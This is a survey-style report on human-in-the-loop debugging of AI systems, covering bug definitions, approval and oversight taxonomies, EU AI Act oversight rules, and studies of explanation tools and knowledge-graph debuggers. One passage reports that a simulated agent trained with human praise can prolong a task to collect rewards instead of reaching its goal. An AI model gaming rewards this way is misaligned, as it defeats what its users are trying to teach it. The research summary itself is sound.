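# Human-in-the-loop debugging of AI systems: how the tools work and whether they help

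## What debugging an AI system with a person in the loop means

In human-in-the-loop debugging, software and a person share the work of finding and repairing faults in an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The software might search for faults, explain them or suggest repairs, and the process pauses at one or more steps for the person's judgement. The person can be the system's developer, a doctor who knows the medical records a model sorts, an ordinary user, or a crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks through an online platform).

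### Why a trained model is hard to debug

When ordinary software fails, a programmer can usually trace the failure to particular lines of code, correct them and run a test that passes or fails. With a machine learning model, programmers write the procedure for learning, but the model's behaviour comes from the examples it learns from. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so there is no single wrong line to correct. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) notes that people can hardly debug behaviour in that form. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) pointed out that when a program is learned from data, its bugs come from faults in the data.

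*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes how a model trained to recognise topics in 20Newsgroups, a collection of discussion posts, can use punctuation marks as clues to the topic, because the people who wrote in one group had their own punctuation habits. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. The model will make mistakes on posts from elsewhere even if the training code has no bugs.

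Faults in a model also compound and interact, whereas a problem in ordinary code tends to have one matching solution. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) draws this contrast in a study of novices who debugged a faulty machine learning script with ChatGPT. Two of the script's errors were plain coding mistakes, but another came from the distribution of the dataset, and reading the code would not reveal it.

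*Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems* (Adnan, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 closed reports of bugs and requested changes in four open-source projects. Of the 64 reports that concerned AI components, 28 needed changes outside the production code, while 15 of the 18 with no AI component needed changes to the code only. These figures slightly overstate the difference, because 17 of the 28 involved updates to software libraries or changes to the computing environment, which ordinary programs need too. The other 11 involved data, prompts (the written instructions a language model receives) or training settings. In one case, developers of AutoGPT, a program that has a language model carry out tasks, solved the problem by rewriting prompts.

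Checking a repair is also harder. Training is partly random, so training the same model again can give a slightly different result. Adnan and colleagues found that developers of the TensorFlow library struggled to tell whether a patch had improved accuracy, because results varied between runs. In such cases, developers run the test many times and compare the results statistically.

### Bugs, risks and the six steps of a repair

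Researchers have used the word "bug" to mean several things in machine learning. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adopt a definition from Adebayo and colleagues (2020), in which a bug is contamination in the learning or prediction process that makes a model give wrong predictions or learn associations that cause errors. The topic classifier that relies on punctuation has a bug by this definition.

Trustworthiness risk is a broader term, meaning a way in which an AI system may fail a requirement such as fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency or safety. Software that sorts job applications might rank women below equally qualified men, yet pass the usual accuracy test because it reproduces past hiring decisions perfectly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether it treated someone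 unfairly, for example in hiring. A mitigation is a change to the data, the model, the prompt or the surrounding system that reduces a risk. For the hiring software, that could mean correcting the training data so that it no longer reflects past discrimination.

In this report, debugging means finding the cause of an error and repairing it, as it does for Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni. Some researchers use the word for finding the cause alone, but including the repair matters in practice. In *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024), a study of people who build AI systems, participants reported in 17 of 34 cases that they had not fixed a trustworthiness problem after finding it. One reason they gave was that the solution took more human effort than they could spare. Among the hypothetical tools they rated most useful was a reference work that matches problems with solutions. Many existing tools don't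 suggest solutions. According to *DeepFix* (2026), which presents a tool for repairing machine learning workflows, the bug reports of an earlier checker, DeepCheck, show that bugs exist but offer no way to fix them.

A full repair has six steps:

1. Detect: notice that the system behaves wrongly or could do so.
2. Explain: show why, either for one output (a local explanation) or for the model's behaviour overall (a global explanation).
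3. Propose: suggest a repair.
4. Approve: a person accepts, edits or rejects the finding or the repair.
5. Apply: make the change.
6. Retest: test the system again, to see whether the bug is gone and whether new ones have appeared.

In practice, people repeat these steps several times, and not always in order. Tools differ mostly in which steps they automate and which they leave to the person. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use as their standard example, the software explained a 20Newsgroups classifier by showing crowdworkers which words had counted most in ten of its predictions. The crowdworkers detected the fault and proposed the repair at the same time by marking words that should not have mattered. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model, with no separate approval step. The model did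 better on new material after each of three rounds.

Sandulu, Šipka and colleagues (2025), in *Actionable Trustworthy AI with a Knowledge-based Debugger*, propose nearly the reverse. Their software would look up likely risks and known repairs in a store of expert knowledge. The user's main role would be to approve changes to the system, which the software would make automatically only after the user explicitly confirms.

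### How much the person can change

A "human in the loop" can therefore have very different amounts of influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies the possibilities using the oracle machine, a model from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is an idealised computer that can pause, send a query to an outside source (the "oracle") and continue with the answer. Here the person is the oracle, and the classification depends on how many of the machine's queries are real. A query is real if different answers would lead to different outputs; the power to stop the machine is not enough.

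In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine finish or halt it. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner that shows a driver one route, which the driver takes or ignores. Mathematically, the machine computes a fixed function of its input, regardless of who is watching.

In an endpoint action, the person answers exactly one real question, at the very end, and that answer is the output. For example, a route planner lists the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient one and a few others, and the driver picks one. In the theory, this is called a many-one reduction.

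In involved interaction, the machine asks the person more than one real question, possibly with no preset limit, and each answer can change what the machine does next. For example, the driver types that they want to visit a sibling. The planner asks when they want to go and what they need to bring, and may then suggest a train or a different day. This kind of interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, which lets the machine solve more problems with the same oracle.

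Under this scheme, a debugging tool that shows one repair with "accept" and "reject" buttons is trivial monitoring, however carefully the person reads, because the person can block the repair but not change it. If the person can edit the repair or choose among several, that one decision shapes the result, as in an endpoint action. If each rejection sends the tool back to look for another cause or repair, for as many rounds as needed, this is an involved interaction. Real tools will not always fit these categories. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave out intermediate cases, such as a single exchange after which the machine does further work on its own.

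The three arrangements tend to fail in different ways. Someone who can only say yes or no is prone to automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output) and approval fatigue (taking less care when there are many requests to approve). Chiodo and colleagues count the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 as trivial monitoring. The car's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before it, which is about as fast as a person can react. An endpoint action depends on one decision, which an incomplete or confusing display can ruin. Involved interaction gives the person the most chances to catch an error, but it also tires people, and a long exchange can look like scrutiny even when the person's answers have barely changed anything.

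The more the person and the machine shape each other's work, the harder it is to tell afterwards which of them caused a failure. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable.

### Why organisations want an approval step

A person is kept in the loop partly because they have information the software lacks. Whether a risk matters depends on what the system is for. Repairs can also conflict, and Sandulu and colleagues point out that improving one aspect of trustworthiness may affect another. Someone has to decide whether a fairer model is worth some lost accuracy, and it is reasonable to want that person to understand the business or the patients involved.

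Accountability is the other main reason to keep a person in the loop. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that a human in the loop gives others confidence that somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has an incentive to prevent it. This only works if the person has real power over the outcome. In the Uber case, the operator bore criminal and civil liability and the company bore none, although investigators had documented the company's poor safety culture. Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's (2019) term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb the blame and so protect the faulty system.

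Then there is regulation, above all in the European Union. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is a self-assessment checklist by an expert group, which revised it after a trial with more than 350 stakeholders. It has seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
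- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- environmental and societal well-being
- accountability

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for sorting CVs and scoring credit. Its human oversight rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

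A developer does not satisfy Article 14 just by approving repairs in a debugging tool, because the article covers oversight of the system in operation, not its development. The article also leaves open how much influence the overseer must have. Chiodo and colleagues read the word "effectively" as ruling out trivial monitoring, but they find nothing in the law that specifies what should replace it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this issue under data protection law in 2023. It held that when a lender relies heavily on an agency's credit score, the score is a solely automated decision, even with a person at the end of the process.

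The high-risk duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the duties in 2026, and the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason.

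### How to tell whether it helps

Researchers can measure the effect of a debugging tool in several ways, which can give different results. The simplest measure is bugs found per minute, but it counts trivial and dangerous bugs equally and doesn't show whether any were fixed. Researchers who count fixed bugs also need to count newly introduced ones. The size of the test matters too, because Adnan and colleagues found repairs that looked good in small experiments but made predictions worse on larger datasets.

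A model's accuracy on data from a source not used in training shows whether the model has stopped relying on a spurious correlation. The punctuation classifier could still rely on punctuation and score very well on more posts by the same authors. Fairness measures compare how a system treats different groups, for example what share of men and what share of women the hiring software shortlists. Finally, researchers ask people how much they trust the model, or test whether they can predict what it will do. Both are useful to know, but a person can trust a model that is still broken.

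Whatever the measure, a study needs to compare the person using the tool with both the person alone and the tool alone. Suppose a developer finds 5 bugs an hour alone and 12 with a tool, but the tool finds 15 when nobody intervenes. The tool helps the developer, but the developer's involvement means 3 fewer bugs are found each hour. A study that never ran the tool alone would miss this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses the term "human augmentation" when the combination beats the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

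Augmentation is common across many kinds of task, but synergy is not. The 2024 analysis found this pattern on average across 370 results from 106 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found it again in an almost entirely different set of studies, all of generative AI. Combinations of people and AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone. (A standard deviation measures how widely results typically spread.) The first figure draws on 1,955 results, but fewer than one in ten of those (171) included the measurement of the AI working alone that the second comparison requires.

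These averages give only a starting expectation for debugging tools. The studies covered many kinds of tasks, their results varied enormously, and AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data with only small checks by the researchers. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is encouraging for tools that divide the six steps this way. But they treat this as a lead for future experiments because the studies differed in many other ways.

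Average performance can also fail to show whether the approver prevents harm, which is the criterion Chiodo and colleagues use instead. An approver who slows down a hundred good repairs may still be worth having if they stop the one that would have done serious damage. To test for this, an experiment has to mix some harmful repairs in with the good ones and count how many the approver catches.

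## What research on people in machine learning workflows has found

Studies of people in machine learning workflows differ mainly in what the person does. The simplest task is to provide labels, the correct answers that a model learns from. In other studies, people steer a model by changing its inputs and watching the results, or correct an explanation of how it reached a prediction. Researchers have also interviewed people who build AI systems about how they oversee the work and which decisions they still want to make themselves.

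### Labelling and steering

In active learning, software chooses which examples a person should label, often the ones the model is least certain about. The model then needs fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. Active learning has worked well for tasks such as sorting text and recognising objects, where labellers are often paid to work over a long period.

Constant questions from a machine work less well when people are trying to teach it something. *Power to the People*, a 2014 review of case studies by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes one in which people taught new concepts to a robot that kept asking questions. The participants found the questions annoying, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching. When the robot asked only some of the time, it learned just as fast and people enjoyed the sessions more. Many preferred to decide for themselves when it could ask.

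People also don't give the kind of feedback a learning algorithm is designed for. When they train a simulated agent with rewards, they praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone found in 2012 that this can lead an agent to avoid the goal its user is teaching it to reach. If the agent adds up rewards over the long run, it can score higher by prolonging the task to collect praise than by finishing it.

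Interactive machine learning gives people more control. The model updates right after each input, and each update is small and affects only one part of the model's behaviour, so people with no training in machine learning can work by trial and error. Amershi and colleagues contrast this with a project in which machine learning specialists sorted proteins into groups, met with biochemists who objected to some of them, then adjusted the settings and brought a new version to the next meeting. The specialists found this so slow that they later wrote algorithms that let people look through many groupings in one sitting.

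Some of this research measured the quality of the models people trained as well as how people felt. CueFlik, for example, learned to sort images from examples the user picked. Users trained better models when the screen showed only the best and worst matches than when it showed every image in ranked order. They also trained better models in the same amount of time when they had an undo function and a history of earlier versions. One participant said working without these was like "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

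More information isn't always better, though. In two labelling studies by Rosenthal and Dey (2010), people were most accurate when the system showed them the context and its best guess, but not how uncertain that guess was. Adding a confidence score to an approval screen may therefore not help.

*A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) is much broader, with a search that goes back to 1990. It sorts the field into work on data, work on training, and work on whole systems designed around human input. Its overview of the data work lists 28 papers but gives results figures for only 14. One method raised a grammar parser's score from 84.2% to 85.9%, and another raised the accuracy of a knowledge discovery tool from 67.7% to 88.2%. But the figures come from different tasks and measures, and the overview doesn't give the human time behind each gain, so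 readers can't tell from it where people should put their effort.

### Correcting a model's explanations

A label gives the right answer without the reason. Even if a person labeled every post in 20Newsgroups correctly, a model trained on those labels could still rely on punctuation. People can supply the reason by highlighting the words that matter or writing it out in a sentence.

Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, describe how models learn from this extra information. (NLP, natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with text.) For highlights, the usual method changes the loss, which is the number that training makes as small as possible:

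total loss = classification loss + Σ distance(aᵢ, âᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the importance the person gives to word i, usually 1 or 0, and âᵢ is the word's importance to the model. If the person marks a comma as 0 and the model relies on it, the distance grows, so training makes the model rely less on the comma.

In a 2007 study that Hartmann and Sonntag cite, annotators took twice as long when they had to highlight words as well as assign labels. Hartmann and Sonntag also found almost no studies that compare methods or types of explanation with each other, so developers have little evidence for choosing one.

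The 2021 survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni covers a narrower case, in which people look at explanations of a trained language model or text classifier and give feedback to fix its bugs. The two authors started from a few well-known papers and followed citations in both directions. They also ran 16 keyword searches on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, took the top 100 results from each and kept the papers that appeared in at least two searches. They checked the remaining 234 papers by hand and ended up with 15 studies, after excluding work that revealed bugs without fixing them, used no explanations or was outside language processing.

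They break each study into three steps: show the person an explanation, collect feedback, and update the model. Their worked example is the 20Newsgroups experiment, in which crowdworkers marked irrelevant words for deletion. Ribeiro and colleagues generated the explanations with LIME, which changes the input slightly, records how the output changes, and scores each word's relevance. They chose explanations with little overlap so that a few would give a rough picture of the whole model. Each retraining also changed the explanations, so people could remove the worst words in the first round and catch subtler ones later.

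In other studies, people changed the model directly. If the model is simple enough, they can adjust its parameters, as in EluciDebug, where users correct a text classifier through its explanations. In FIND, they switch off faulty features in a neural network. Direct changes are quick because they need no retraining, but people may have to guess how large to make them. Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) raised a word's weight by 20% for one class and lowered it by 20% for the other. This gave good results, though it isn't clear why 20% was the right amount.

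The three steps don't include a separate retest. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that this is risky, because corrections that each improve one prediction can together make the model worse overall. They recommend that the software recalculate the model's overall results after each adjustment and let the person undo that adjustment.

Their table of the 15 studies gives these counts:

| Aspect | Number of studies |
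|---|---|
| Task | Text classification 13, other tasks only 2 |
| Model | Naive Bayes 5, logistic regression 4, pretrained language models 2, others 4 |
| Source of the bug (some studies used several) | Misleading patterns already in the data 10, too little training data 4, wrong labels added on purpose 3, tests on unfamiliar kinds of data 3 |
| Who gave the feedback | Selected participants 7, simulated people 4, crowdworkers 3, not reported 1 |

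These 15 studies are a narrow basis for conclusions about debugging AI in general. Nine used naive Bayes or logistic regression, simple statistical models that rely mostly on which words appear in a text. Only two used pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and today's models are far more capable. Every dataset was in English, and five studies used the same one, 20Newsgroups.

Four studies involved no real people. Koh and Liang (2017), for instance, flipped 10% of the labels in their training data and used the true labels in place of human feedback. All three studies of wrong labels were simulations like this. Such simulations can show that a method puts suspicious examples in front of a reviewer, but not how many a tired or distracted reviewer would correct.

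Many of the bugs were also easy to fix. Lakkaraju and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that simple text clean-up, such as deleting punctuation or names, would have removed some of them without any human feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that feedback helped only a little when the model was already reasonably good. Most of the 15 studies compared a model before and after debugging, or versions of one tool, so they provide little evidence about which kind of explanation or feedback works best. In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had not seen these methods in wide use outside research.

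### How people respond when asked for feedback

The survey also collects findings, some from outside language processing, on the people who give the feedback. People found explanations made of rules or keywords easier to understand than ones that showed similar training examples. Some couldn't see why the absence of a word would make a model more certain. In another study, showing people everything inside a model made them worse at spotting its flaws, probably because there was too much to take in.

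After seeing an explanation, people usually want to give more feedback than "right" or "wrong". Their feedback is incomplete, though, because they concentrate on the few features that differ most from what they expected and ignore the others. People without technical training are also bad at adjusting numerical weights, so it is more realistic to ask them to strike out an irrelevant word than to decide whether its weight should be 0.3 or 0.4.

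Studies disagree about how giving feedback affects people's trust in a model. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations of a poor model lowered trust, and that trust recovered when people could give feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) found that giving feedback lowered trust, whether or not the model improved. Frustration was highest when people saw an explanation but couldn't respond to it. Some participants expected the model to improve after their session even if they had given it no feedback.

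Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend getting feedback from developers or subject experts where possible, because seeing a model's flaws can put ordinary users off it. They also consider it safer to collect feedback from several people than from one, and say people should be able to check and change their feedback before it takes effect.

### What practitioners say about automation

Interviews are a good way to learn what developers need, how they work and what they object to, but they can't show whether the systems got better. That requires measuring the system before and after, and preferably comparing it with one built another way.

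For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 users of automated machine learning, software that chooses and tunes a model with little human input, between October 2019 and March 2020. The participants ranged from novices to experienced researchers. On average, they spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of those tasks by hand. They also stayed involved in the part the software was supposed to automate. They ruled out some types of model in advance to shorten the search, and several built their own models to check the software's results.

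Some participants had good reason to check their tools' results. One participant's tool reported about 94% accuracy, but the participant saw nothing close to that after exporting and trying the model. Six participants said they switched to fully manual work when they needed to understand and justify a model for an important project. But one researcher said the software had found models that the researcher would never have tried and that beat the conventional choices.

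Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 people, none of whom relied on the automation tools of 2019 and 2020 to work without human involvement. Most of those tools offered little help with cleaning data. The interviews don't support their conclusion that complete automation is infeasible, since later tools may not have the same gaps.

In a more recent interview study, *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025), one participant preferred to have ChatGPT write debugging code and then refine it over several prompts, despite knowing about specialised tools. The study's sign-up survey drew 228 responses, of which 172 passed an attention check, but the researchers had interviewed only four people by the time they published. All four were academics, one of whom also had industry experience.

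These participants doubted that debugging could be fully automatic. One said that a tool could check the shapes of the arrays of numbers passing through a network, but that deeper problems needed a person. Another argued that the more a tool does at once, the more assumptions it makes and the sooner one fails. But they still wanted more automation than they had. One asked for a tool that would notice rising errors on test data and suggest a remedy, such as a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training) or more data.

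The same study shows that this kind of evidence lacks measurements of whether a repair worked. A participant noticed that a model was especially bad at recognising names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, found more data with such names and retrained the model. By the participant's account the repair was complete, but Zohra and Johnson give no accuracy figures from before or after it.

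In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) analysed the diaries of two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot at a software company, along with interviews with eight AI experts. The chatbot's first version drew its answers from the product manuals, but the manuals often differed from how support staff solved problems. The team rebuilt it around procedures that people had written, and gave support staff a web page where they could update topics and log questions the chatbot had failed to answer.

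From this material, Suksakul and colleagues derive four themes: who has authority over the system, how teams refine it, what limits they work under, and how they coordinate. Their main point is that oversight was recurring work throughout the project. People kept renegotiating who could decide what, and they had to settle cases where the automatic scores and the support staff's judgement disagreed. The engineers tracked the chatbot's accuracy, but the paper doesn't report the figures, so we can't tell whether the oversight helped. Interviews with agent developers, such as the ones done for the AGDebugger tool, can't settle that question either.

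### Whether people read explanations correctly

A person who approves a repair because of an explanation has to understand the explanation. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) with data scientists, who should be good at it. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, such as missing values and duplicate categories, then built six such problems into an exercise on US census data, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the model's predictions jump at 38.

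Eleven data scientists each used one of two tools to explore the data and the model. One was SHAP, which uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The other displayed a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input, so people can see each effect on its own chart. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Only four noticed the problem with age. Another saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

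In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with deliberately rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but the researchers found no difference in how many voiced suspicions or in how ready they thought the model was for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated it as ready.

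One participant approved of the model because it "correctly" predicted higher incomes for widowed people, who were likely to have inherited money. This confuses the model with the world, because SHAP can show that being widowed raised the model's prediction, but not that it raises anyone's income. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a review of research papers that use SHAP or LIME, treats this confusion as misuse. Its definition of misuse even includes claiming that an input is associated with the real outcome, if the only evidence is an explanation of the model. The mistake matters for debugging because people who can think of a plausible real-world reason for a model's behavior may mistake a bug for a discovery.

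Everyone in the 2020 study had an explanation tool, so it couldn't show whether they would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 119 machine learning practitioners and similar census data. Some worked without a dedicated explanation tool and had to find or write code to inspect the model. Others got ready-made charts or an interactive tool. People with the ready-made charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without a tool, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. The researchers attribute this to people settling for an answer that seems good enough, which a chart gives them quickly.

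The researchers had expected interactive tools to make people think harder. Participants who used them also settled for inaccurate answers, reported more mental effort, and found the tools harder to use. The group without a tool had the hardest task by design, which could have skewed the comparison. If less determined people dropped out of that group, its results would look better than they should, although the researchers provided hints to keep people from giving up.

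The two studies conflict on whether experience makes people more careful. In the 2020 study, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical explanations. In the 2024 study, experience with machine learning or explanation tools didn't stop people from settling for a quick answer. Accurate answers were associated with lower confidence, more scepticism and lower ratings for ease of use. That last result comes from an exploratory analysis and doesn't show causation, but it is a reason not to judge a debugging tool by how much its users like it.

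## The DFKI debugger: risks and mitigations from a knowledge base

Few developers know both the law on AI and the technical ways to make a model fairer or more robust. In October 2025, Sandulu and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) proposed putting that knowledge into a database and building a debugger on top of it. Their position paper gives the design and the reasons for it, but no results from a working version and no user study.

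Sandulu and colleagues have small and medium-sized companies in mind. The ALTAI checklist includes advice to seek outside help, which small companies often can't afford, and the standards keep changing. Engineers also struggle to turn legal language into specifications. Sandulu and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 79% of technical workers wanted concrete resources for ethical questions. They point out that organisations using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, have to work out their own processes for handling risk.

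### How the knowledge base grows

The knowledge base is a knowledge graph, a network in which each link represents one fact. A link and the two things it connects form a triplet of subject, predicate and object, as in "Paris – is the capital of – France". The object of one triplet can be the subject of another, so software can follow a chain of links from a type of dataset to a risk, and then to a repair.

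Sandulu and colleagues want software to build most of this graph from regulations, guidelines and knowledge that users add. To illustrate the steps with an example that isn't from their paper, suppose a new guideline contains these two sentences: "Some datasets have far more examples from one group than from another. Giving the smaller group's examples more weight can reduce this."

A language model splits the document into chunks and then into sentences. Next, the software turns the sentences into triplets. It has to identify what words like "this" refer to, a task called co-reference resolution, because the second sentence makes little sense without the first. In this example, it might extract the triplet "giving examples more weight – can reduce – having more examples from one group".

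Other documents might call the same method "reweighting" or "instance weighting", so the software normalises the triplet by replacing its wording with standard terms from a schema, a fixed list of the parts of an AI system and its development. The last row of this table is the result, and the other three rows are already in the graph.

| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| training dataset | can have | group imbalance |
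| group imbalance | can cause | more errors for the smaller group |
| more errors for the smaller group | threatens | fairness |
| reweighting | mitigates | group imbalance |

Finally, the software compares the triplet with the graph. It finds no match, so it treats the triplet as new and prompts the user to validate it, which is the first point of approval. If the user agrees, the software adds the triplet to the graph, where it can affect every later search.

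### How the debugger finds and applies a repair

Suppose a company wants to debug a model that shortlists job applicants. It trained the model on 10,000 past applications, 8,000 from men and 2,000 from women, with managers' past decisions as the right answers. The user describes the dataset and the rest of the system to the debugger, which maps the description to terms in the graph. It maps "80% men" to "group imbalance", which the graph links to the risk that the model will make more mistakes about women and so treat them unfairly.

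The debugger retrieves known mitigations for this risk and evaluates whether the risk is relevant in context. The imbalance matters a great deal in a hiring model, but it might not matter in a model that only checks whether applicants have attached a CV. The paper doesn't specify how the software would make this judgement.

The debugger then reports the risk and proposes reweighting. Each woman's application would count 2.5 times and each man's 0.625 times, so that each group carries the weight of 5,000 applications. The software makes the change only if the user explicitly confirms it, which is the second point of approval. When it can't make a change itself, such as collecting more applications from women, it gives the user instructions. The process repeats until the user considers the system compliant enough.

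The design has no separate step for retesting the model. The user can run the debugger again, but another search of the graph wouldn't show whether the model now treats women better. The graph is meant to include metrics for requirements such as fairness, so a working version could add this test. The paper also doesn't specify whether the user can edit a proposal or only accept or refuse it.

### What a reviewer of triplets can miss

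The closest evidence on correcting machine-extracted rules comes from insurance. Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, had a language model translate an insurance policy of 20 to 50 pages into logical rules, once per policy. For each claim, a smaller model picked out the people and facts involved. A theorem prover, which is software that works out what follows from a set of rules, then decided whether the policy covered the claim. Each rule has this form:

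for all x₁, …, xₙ: (C₁ or … or Cₖ) → G

Each C is a set of conditions, such as "x₁ cancelled a trip, x₂ is ill and x₂ is a relative of x₁". G is the outcome, such as "the policy covers x₁". The definition of "relative" matters because a policy might not include cousins.

With the rules as the model had extracted them, the system decided 72.94% of travel claims correctly. After people corrected the rules, it reached 87.17%. The most accurate language model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 76.50% when it read the policy and the claims directly. The gain came from three kinds of correction:

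| Correction | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adding missing clauses | 4.71 |
| Adding missing predicates (the terms needed to express a clause) | 4.82 |
| Redefining ambiguous predicates | 4.70 |

This shows how much corrections could improve accuracy, but not how much of that improvement an ordinary reviewer would achieve, because Peer and Stabinger designed the system and made the corrections themselves. They did compare the rules with the policy text without looking at the test claims, though. The breakdown covers one policy and 130 claims, and today's models may make fewer extraction errors, which would leave less for people to correct.

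About two-thirds of the gain came from adding things the model had left out. This is a problem for the DFKI design, in which the user validates new triplets. If the software skips a clause, it produces no triplet and the user has nothing to check. The same happens if the software wrongly matches a new duty to one already in the graph. Peer and Stabinger found the gaps by going through the policy rule by rule. Users of the DFKI tool would also need to see the source text, including the sentences that produced no triplets.

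It's also unclear whether the fixed schema is worth the effort. In *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (Baldwin and Ghanavati, 2026), five language models built graphs from the AI Act and two other documents on AI risk, then answered 42 questions. They did at least as well when they chose their own labels as when they were limited to seven types of entity and six types of relation. All five gave better answers with a graph than without one, by 0.17 to 0.55 points on a five-point scale. But the models received passages from the original documents only when they also had a graph, so the passages could account for some or all of the gain.

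Baldwin and Ghanavati also found that the graphs handled lists badly. A single entry might summarise several of the high-risk uses in the AI Act, so answers left some out. In a debugger, an error like this could cause a search for "recruitment" to return nothing.

### Risks that are not in the graph

If the managers in the hiring example turned down qualified women, the model will learn to do the same, and reweighting makes each of those wrong decisions count 2.5 times. The four triplets in the table don't cover this risk. The debugger would report the imbalance and the user would approve a repair that looks sensible, but the wrong decisions, which are the more serious fault, would remain in the training data.

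To cover risks the graph is missing, Sandulu and colleagues want to keep adding new regulations, case studies and feedback, which is more than a single developer could keep up with. A large catalogue probably contains more risks than most developers would think of, but users can only add a missing risk if they already know about it.

A test of a similar tool gives some idea of how many risks this approach can miss. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that drafts a risk report for an AI model, using 649 past incidents and the model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits) of similar models. The researchers tested it on popular models whose developers had already listed risks. Using the five most similar model cards, the tool found 71% of the listed risks, but only 32% of what it retrieved was on the lists. Even with 15 cards, it found only 78% of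 the listed risks, and the share of retrieved risks that were on the lists fell to 15%. The researchers checked the extra risks for ten models and judged that many were real ones the developers had left out.

A catalogue can also lack whole categories. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) first compared new AI products with 2,034 past incidents using eight features, such as the type of technology and the field of use. They added 13 more, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and legal jurisdiction, in response to comments from 21 people who tried the tool. The products also changed quickly. Autonomous agents rose from 1.0% of the products in the first collection, which ended in October 2024, to 18.0% of those added by June 2026.

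Even a complete graph is useful only if the system is described well enough. The closest working counterpart to the DFKI design is TERE4AI, which *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tests on two open-source systems. TERE4AI stores the AI Act as a knowledge graph, reads a system's documentation, and proposes values for 44 facts that determine the system's legal risk level. A person can change these values before a fixed script assigns the level. A language model then writes requirements for the system.

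For one of the two test systems, a tool that ranks CVs, TERE4AI read three files and left 38 of the 44 facts unknown. Most of the five experts agreed with every fact it did propose, and they rated nearly all of the 37 requirements they checked, from both systems, as correct and complete. But a requirement counted as complete if it covered the provisions it cited, so the ratings don't measure whether the missing facts would have led to other requirements. The researchers also accepted all the proposed facts unchanged when they ran the tool, so they didn't test whether a person would catch a wrong one.

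Another way to find risks is to measure the system. *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight* (Ottun, 2025), a University of Tartu thesis, presents SPATIAL, a proof-of-concept architecture that adds trustworthiness metrics to an AI application and shows them to human experts on a dashboard. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately changed labels in a medical application's training data and tracked the effect on accuracy and on the model's explanations. Other experiments tested how much load the software could handle. None of these experiments tested whether experts make better decisions with the dashboard.

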